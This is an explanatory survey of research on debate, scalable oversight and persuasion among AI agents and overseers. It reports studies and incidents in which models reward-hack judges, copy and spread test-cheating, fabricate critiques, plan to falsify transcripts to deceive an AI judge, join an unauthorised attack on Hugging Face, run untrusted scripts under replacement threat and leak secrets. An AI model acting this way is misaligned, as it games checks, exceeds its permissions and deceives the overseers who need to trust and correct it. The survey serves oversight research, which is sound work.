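These experiments usually count a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer. But a model may sincerely believe the wrong answer, or defend the right one without believing it. In 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separated sincerity from correctness by asking models for their views on subjective questions before they debated. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed.

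This gives some support to the central claim of debate, since debaters seem to do worse when they argue for something they don't believe. However, if both debaters share a false belief, the one defending the truth is at a disadvantage.

The disadvantage that models have when arguing against their beliefs may not last. Most debate experiments used models trained in ways that encourage honesty, which may make them poor liars, and further training to win debates could remove that weakness. In the same 2025 study, arguments that went against a model's beliefs were rated higher for quality in direct comparisons, even though they persuaded less often. Models that could choose a side tended to choose the one the judge seemed to favour over the one they believed, so a judge that reveals its opinion may hear more arguments for it.

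When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Letting both speak at once removes that advantage but not differences in skill, so Irving and colleagues recommended using the same model on both sides. The legal experiments by Suttle and Lillis showed that a stronger advocate can win more often even when sides are assigned at random.

### Training models to win debates

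Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most of the experiments above only instructed existing models to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve mathematics problems, and its reward depended on whether a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

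Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model directly on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of a small gap. Preventing the later decline mattered more, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

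The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead the players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations and flaws, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, though it hadn't in the experiments with untrained debaters.

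The researchers also trained a critic on the right answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth about whether a solution was correct. The critic improved only slowly. A separate test showed that it could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. A capable opponent may easily refute a lie and still fail to persuade a weak or stubborn judge.

All of this concerns mathematics, where whether a step is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in tasks that involve values or ambiguity. Deciding whether a flaw is "serious", as a reviewer might, is one such task.

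### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system becomes stronger. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert differences in skill into chances of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

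"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests models in four games that represent oversight. One is debate, with the judge as overseer. In the others, the overseer has to find a hidden flaw in code, identify a secret enemy in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. From the results, the paper estimates how skill at each game rises with general ability and calculates the overseer's chance of success.

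| Game | Overseer's estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The figures for debate and the other games are not comparable, although debate looks by far the safest. A judge that flipped a coin would be right half the time in a debate, and the estimated advantage over chance is less than two points. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never succeed.

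The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps in capability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51% (0.8³). Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, and the chance of success still generally fell as the gap between the first and last models grew.

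A more hopeful result is that, on the main set of debate questions, judges did better as their general ability rose, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating them. This is partly because each debater faces an equal opponent, so their strengths tend to cancel out. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, though the flaws that worked were no harder to detect. These estimates are a poor guide to the exact odds for current systems, because they depend on straight lines fitted to the results of models from 2025 or earlier.

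### Debaters that fail together

When the same model argues both sides, the debaters are equally able, but they are likely to miss the same things. If neither notices a security flaw, neither will point it out to the judge. A different model might notice the flaw, but if that model is less able, its opponent may win by arguing better, regardless of the facts.

More judges may not help if they are all copies of one model. When Carro and colleagues had people vote on the answer after reading a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold false beliefs, improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

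The debaters might also cooperate. A critic that wants a code change approved could raise weak objections and let the author answer them. The judge would then have more reason to approve the change than if it had heard no critic. Irving and colleagues made the game strictly competitive partly to prevent this. They warned that if the rules rewarded both agents for appearing honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, so their estimates don't include this risk.

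Some researchers think a degree of cooperation between the models would be useful. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can check, and reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. This method could help a judge that is easily impressed by a good speaker, but it gives the judge less protection if both models favor the same wrong verdict.

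The closest test of cooperation is a set of 2026 training experiments in which Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to help mislead a weakened judge, while still rewarding each for beating the other. The solver soon ignored its instruction and learned to solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate training. The critic kept inventing flaws, and the judge became less accurate. Competition can therefore override an instruction to cooperate, at least for one of the two players. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because a model with a goal of its own might be harder to change than one only told to mislead.

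## How influence spreads among AI agents that work together

Unlike models in a debate, agents on the same team usually have no incentive to expose each other's errors. They read each other's code and messages and may notice a colleague's mistake, but none of them has formal power to approve or reject the work. Influence among them can therefore do harm even if no one wrongly approves anything. An agent may break a rule because a colleague broke it first, or ignore a danger because it is in someone else's part of the project.

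### One accepted shortcut in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 submissions, to measure how rule-breaking passes between agents. Vaid set each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Vaid told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Agents cheated if they wrote code that passed the faulty test, instead of failing it or reporting it as honest agents did.

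The main result comes from teams of 4 or 16 agents that could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

This 90-point gap probably overstates the effect of the example. Live teammates had produced the records, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead the next to cheat even without an example. Vaid removed this confound in a later experiment by planting the cheats. The table shows how often each model then cheated.

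| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single planted cheat still raised the rate by 41 to 77 points. Luna's high baseline seems to come from one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence and had no record to copy from cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without the sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68.

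Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will resist bad examples just because a related model did. About four-fifths of Vaid's submissions came from Luna, and most of the more detailed results cover only that model.

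### Why an example can work without an argument

Nobody in these records argued for cheating. Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied it. The "accepted" label may act as permission, because it shows that the system lets cheating through even though the instructions forbid it. The cheat also shows an agent whose correct code keeps failing how to write code that passes.

The experiments support both explanations. When Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The acceptance evidently mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat even when told of the reversal.

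Vaid also looked for an internal sign of permission in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by training a probe to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so these scores add little to the results on behaviour.

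The most important experiment for oversight replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. It is hard to know how many would have cheated anyway, because the rate when no cheat was visible ranged from 0% to 44% across Vaid's experiments. Still, rejecting bad work may not stop it from influencing other agents that can still read it.

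Open encouragement had no such effect. When the cheater posted a chat message endorsing its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

In another experiment, arguments from teammates made an agent less likely to break a rule. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a test by the security company Check Point in which an agent had to write a financial report but could not open the folder that held a file it needed without breaking a rule. The agent read messages that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates. When the teammates did not try to influence it, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. When they insisted that the restriction no longer applied, argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or asked it to return a favour, the rate fell to between 9% and 17%.

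In a separate series, teammates first agreed to follow the rule and then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate had changed its mind and in 98% when eight had.

The researchers tested a single model and adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which made the agent easier to sway in either direction. The contrast between argument and example is still striking, and it complicates the results from AI reviewers, where Smith and colleagues found that arguments worked well when a reviewer had to decide how serious a flaw was. In Laurmaa's test, the rule was a flat prohibition, and the agent treated arguments against it as a reason to keep following it, but example still worked.

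Influence by example is also harder to detect afterwards. In more than 400 runs in which the agent broke the rule, it never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. An auditor who read only its explanations would have missed the cause, as with the explanations some of the AI judges gave.

### Networks and warnings

Vaid tested how far cheating spreads in 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no label marked any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

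Most of the first 11% must have cheated without having seen a cheat, because the planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 live agents in a network. One likely cause is seeing honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of the agents who had an empty record. The second problem produced no cheating in 3,055 submissions, so the evidence that cheating spreads through a network comes from a single problem.

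Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, 12% instead of 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". This may help explain a case from Google DeepMind, which had 100 agents work on mathematics problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), some agents learned to cheat and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it.

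Vaid also tested whether the influence outlasted the task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Most of the influence seems to have stayed in the conversation, as one would expect of models whose only memory is the text in their context.

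Agents on a team can also influence each other without breaking any rule. For example, the research agents in the experiments by Smith and colleagues redirected another agent's work, and models can pass an argument along a chain.

### Rank and requests for help

Many agent teams have a hierarchy, with one agent giving tasks to others. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether rank alone makes a model more persuasive. The study assigned six models to pairs of roles such as school principal and teacher, or lead and junior developer. In some conversations the higher-ranking agent tried to persuade the other, and in the rest the lower-ranking one did.

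Higher rank raised the persuader's success rate slightly, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model. For GPT-5, the rate was 15.7% when the persuader was the junior partner and 18.2% when it was the senior one. Targets also complied with improper requests more often when the requester was senior, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. The requests came from a standard set that includes some as mild as telling a dirty joke, so these figures don't measure willingness to do serious harm. The study had no pairs of equal rank, so it can't show whether seniority made agents more persuasive or being junior made them less so.

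The gap changed little with the length of the conversation. For GPT-5, it was 2.9 points after five turns and 2.8 after fifteen. In a 2024 simulation where models played prisoners trying to win concessions from guards, most successful persuasion also came early in the conversation. Rank seems to give a small advantage at the start that stays about the same as the conversation continues.

Real agents may face more direct pressure. In a preliminary trial from November 2026 by AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, coding agents revealed a secret in 15% of 181 runs in which other agents approached them for help, compared with one of 43 other runs (2%). Because the comparison group was so small, its true rate could be as high as 12%, so the trial is better evidence that such leaks happen than of how much the other agents increased them.

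Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* that agents in the trial also ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told they would be replaced if they failed. Threats had little effect on the reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiments. A worker that needs to finish its own task may be easier to pressure than a reviewer with nothing to finish, but one preliminary trial of cheap coding models isn't enough evidence to establish that.

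### When nobody owns the problem

Agents can also affect each other's behaviour simply by dividing up the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

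The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, so the average is at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and a missed case was fatal.

A single agent tended to protect patients more than a team did. In the basic team, a manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the project. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one of the study's tasks and the smallest on another.

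Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. An agent assigned to one part of the software might never run the whole system and so never see that the system missed sick patients. An agent that did see this might ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. The researchers used a model to identify these behaviours in the agents' transcripts and found a statistical link between them and the worse outcomes.

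Their experiments with the team's structure are stronger evidence, because they changed who was responsible. The gap on the sepsis task remained when programmers reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and when every programmer was told to take personal responsibility for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

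Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked for three of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy. The added emphasis on safety can't fully explain these results, because the unsuccessful instructions to reviewers and programmers also stressed safety. The difference was that one agent had both the duty to check the whole system and the power to fix it.

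These programmers accepted a dangerous system without anyone persuading them to. An agent that does its own part well, as instructed, may provide no check on its colleagues, which matters for any plan that relies on fellow agents to notice trouble.

### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented real case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the messages and the agents' own records over six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

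Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how to cheat the scoring. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This suggests that the agents were following each other's example, but they also had other reasons. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or repay them. Some had several reasons. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. Stated reasons may also leave out peer influence, as they did in Laurmaa's test.

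Some agents did try to persuade each other with arguments. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to run risky experiments for the benefit of the group. One agent agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have then run the experiment.

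An objection could also stop another agent's plan. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. Such restraint was rare. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did.

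The incident can't show how often peers cause a well-behaved agent to misbehave. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were exploring ways to cheat, so the others' behaviour may have helped them justify what they were already inclined to do. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but the incident shows that agents can influence each other on a large scale without researchers arranging it.

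Other cases reveal less about persuasion. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers and ways around the limits on their test environment. They were probably a different group, and sharing answers with willing agents doesn't require persuasion.

### Whether agents talked an overseer round

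None of the known oversight failures in the July incident involved agents persuading an AI overseer to approve something it shouldn't have. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

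The agents did, however, prepare to deceive an AI judge. They believed a model would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of faked results. No such judge existed, so nobody knows whether the deception would have worked. But these agents set out to mislead an overseer without being told to, unlike the persuaders in the review experiments, and they planned to do it by falsifying the evidence rather than arguing about it.

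A separate incident came closer to an attempt to win approval. Anderson describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Like a code reviewer, a maintainer decides what goes into a project, but this one ran an outside project and did not oversee the agent.

The investigation of the July incident also showed that text can sway an AI judge even when it wasn't written to persuade. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The agents had written that reasoning for themselves while they worked.

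## Training models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

A developer could try to train an overseer to keep its judgment when challenged, but some objections are right, so an overseer that never changes its judgment is as faulty as one that always does. An objection can have four outcomes, since it can be right or wrong and the overseer can accept or reject it.

| First decision | Not moved by the objection | Moved by the objection |
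|---|---|---|
| Right | Holds firm | Misled |
| Wrong | Stubborn | Corrected |

Training that rewards a model for repeating its first answer will encourage it to resist good arguments as well as bad ones, because the model repeats its answer in both cases.

Whether objections help on balance depends on how often the first decision is right. Suppose a target is right at first in a share a of cases. It then loses a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. As Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, points out, its accuracy changes by

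(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if c/k is greater than a/(1 − a).

Lee tested small open models with an objection that gave no reason. Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of exam questions correctly. After the objection, it changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones but corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens, which left little room to reason, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly.

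Objections have a harder time improving an overseer that is already accurate. If its first decision is right 95% of the time, objections improve its accuracy only if the share of wrong decisions it corrects is more than 19 times the share of right decisions it reverses. This calculation treats a wrong approval as no worse than a wrong rejection.

### Turning conversations into preferences

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced persuasion-balanced training, which teaches models both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second to answer tended to copy the first. The models then took turns as persuader and target. The persuader wrote alternative messages that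 appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the target wrote one reply that gave in and one that resisted. Each message started a new branch, producing a tree of possible discussions.

Each message got one point if its answer was right, and its total score also included the scores of all the messages that followed from it. One question was which singer had recorded three James Bond themes, and the right answer was Shirley Bassey. When the other model argued for Paul McCartney, the target model's reply that stuck with Bassey scored higher than the one that gave in, partly because it led to more right answers later. If the target had started with McCartney, giving in to an argument for Bassey would have scored higher.

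The researchers paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring alternatives from the same point in the discussion. Examples of resistance were more common than examples of acceptance, so they discarded some to balance the two. This left 3,554 pairs for training.

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For a conversation x with a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, training tries to reduce

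loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A|x) / p₀(A|x)) − log(p(B|x) / p₀(B|x)) ] ).

p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave at the start of this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change counts. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket is then log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula is the same for any pairs, so the choice of pairs determines whether the model learns to resist, to accept or to do each when appropriate.

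### Why training only on resistance fails

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared balanced training with training on only one kind of pair. In half of their test conversations, the target began with a right answer and heard an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half it began with a wrong answer and heard an argument for the right one. The table shows how often two Llama models kept a right answer and how often they switched to one.

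| Training | 8B: right answers kept | 8B: wrong answers corrected | 70B: right answers kept | 70B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Acceptance only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only on resistance made both models stubborn. It didn't help the larger one keep its right answers, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. But a test that contained only misleading arguments would have made this training look best. On a separate set of misinformation, for example, the 70B model adopted the false claim 61% of the time without training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after resistance-only training.

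Balanced training seems to have taught the models to compare answers. The researchers could predict 96% of the 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. A model that decides this way is well protected on questions where it has a good sense of which answer is likelier, but less so on questions it knows little about or against a persuader that can make a wrong answer seem plausible.

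The training also made a pair of models' accuracy depend less on which model spoke first. The researchers had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with an untrained 8B model. Both had already answered alone, so the model that spoke first was also the first to respond to the other's answer. Without training, the two models' average accuracy after the discussion was 74.8% if the 8B model spoke first and 68.7% if the 70B model did. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model often talked it out of a right answer. After balanced training of the 70B model, the figures were 75.1% and 73.2%. On commonsense questions, which the training had not covered, the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

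### Corrective and misleading arguments on knowledge and safety

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, uses 1,300 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 multiple-choice questions about safety. The researchers set aside half of the questions for training and tested nine models on the other half. In their test, called DuET-PD, they first asked the model a question. If it answered correctly, they gave it three misleading appeals for a plausible wrong answer. If it answered incorrectly, they gave it three appeals for the right one. Both kinds of appeal opened by asserting that some answer was correct, so the model had to judge them by their content and its own knowledge. The appeals used evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotion, and a simpler version just repeated the claim. After each appeal, the researchers asked the original question again but left this check out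 of the conversation history.

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the exam questions correctly at the start and 27.32% after three misleading appeals, so it lost about half of its right answers. When the appeals were corrective, it corrected 85% of its wrong answers. On safety questions, it changed its answers less often in both directions, losing 12% of its right answers and correcting 26% of its wrong ones.

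On the exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B adopted almost any answer the persuader proposed. It corrected 99% of its wrong answers but also gave up 97% of its right ones.

Tan and colleagues then used DPO to train one version of this model only to resist misleading appeals and another, Holistic DPO, to also accept corrective ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies for both. They also tried instructing the model, without any training, to weigh evidence carefully and accept correct information.

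| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam: right answers kept | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers kept | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 98.7% | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| Instruction only | 5.2% | 98.6% | 19.0% | 87.3% |
| Resistance-only DPO | 93.4% | 14.4% | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 26.5% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Holistic DPO raised the model's accuracy on safety questions after misleading appeals from 4.21% to 76.54%. Part of this gain came from better first answers, as accuracy before persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. Without that improvement, the same resistance would have produced about 62% accuracy, so most of the gain came from resisting persuasion. The 70.3% for corrections is less certain, because the trained model got only 52 safety test questions wrong at first.

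The exam results are much weaker. The trained model still lost nearly three-quarters of its right answers, and training raised its accuracy after misleading appeals only from 1.25% to 9.93%. One likely reason is that an 8B model can often recognise an unsafe answer but knows too little about law or chemistry to tell a true correction from a false one. This suggests that training would help an overseer most with clear violations and least with technical claims it can't assess.

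Results also vary between models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* describes training six models only to resist persuasion, using 400 examples each. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60% to 99%, but Llama-3.3-70B's barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.7%. Prompting worked better than training for the Llama model, whose resistance rose to 39% when it was instructed to keep correct answers. The two models went through different training procedures, which may explain some of the contrast. The tests contained no valid corrections, so GPT-4o-mini's 99% could owe a good deal to a general tendency to keep its answers, right or wrong.

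Rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee resistance either. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on quizzes with simulated peers. The most successful version was more accurate overall, but the peers' influence lowered its accuracy more than it had before training.

### The trade-off in recent models

Stronger models still show this trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI on questions where a user or an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, proposed a different answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the proposed answers were right,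 so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the valid corrections from reliable sources.

The researchers found the same pattern within single models, where differences between models could not explain it. Instructions to resist users' mistaken beliefs also made models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources, although the instructions mentioned only users. In two small open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections.

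*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows how training can create this problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, on a mix of examples that rewarded it for resisting bare pressure and for accepting claims that came with a rationale. The labels did not depend on whether the source was reliable. As the researchers gave more weight to acceptance, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of sources no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. No mix produced a model that did both well. Before this training, the model had accepted reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected the coin-toss sources 52% of the time, so the training had weakened its ability to tell them apart.

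Persuasion-balanced training and Holistic DPO avoid part of this problem because their labels depend on which answer is right. But a model can learn from such labels only if it has some way to tell which answer that is. Otherwise it may learn little, as the exam results show.

Yang and Yeung addressed this problem by stating each source's reliability in the training examples. When a question has two possible answers and a source disagrees with the model, the model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose the model is 70% sure and the source is right 75% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the model's answer is right become (0.7/0.3) × (0.25/0.75), or about 0.78, so it should switch. If the model had been 80% sure, the odds would be about 1.33, and it should keep its answer. After DPO on these training examples, the model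 made the right choice in 84% of cases, up from 64%.

The trained model also gave more weight to a source's stated accuracy than to its prestige. This would be useful because claims of authority can be very persuasive. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses when a simulated chief of medicine disagreed over three turns, compared with 16% when a user expressed doubt. But Yang and Yeung's model took the accuracy figure from the message itself rather than from a separate record of the source's performance, so an agent seeking approval could make up a high figure.

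Another approach is to separate pressure from evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines pressure as disagreement that adds no new information, and evidence as a message that does add some. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the two without training the model. They ask it to quote the parts of its input that contain pressure and the parts that contain evidence, then reduce its attention to the first and increase its attention to the second. In one test, a user pushed a wrong answer while a supplied text supported a different one. The method reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% of cases, and increased how often it followed the text from 44.0% to 58.2%.

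However, that test treated the supplied text as correct even though the researchers had deliberately made it contradict the facts. An overseer using this method might give extra weight to a forged test report. False claims were the most effective form of influence in the experiments with AI reviewers, and this method could make an overseer more vulnerable to them.

### Persuaders stronger than those in training

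No published study appears to have tested whether this kind of training works against persuaders stronger than those used in training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a 70B model on discussions between much smaller models, then paired it with an 8B partner. In a separate test, they exposed the model to new misinformation but did not vary the persuader's strength. In DuET-PD, GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the appeals for both training and testing. GPT-4o-mini is somewhat stronger than the target, Llama-3.1-8B, so a weaker model can learn to resist appeals written by a stronger one. But those appeals were written in advance, and a live persuader could have answered the target's objections.

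This protection may weaken. Attackers tend to succeed more often as they become more capable relative to their targets, and a target that compares the plausibility of two answers is protected only if the persuader can't make the wrong one look better. Developers can also train persuaders. The trained persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) worked even on targets that weren't used in its training, as in Cheng and You's experiments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding persuaders only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. An agent rewarded for approvals could also practise against the same reviewer that a developer had trained to resist persuasion.

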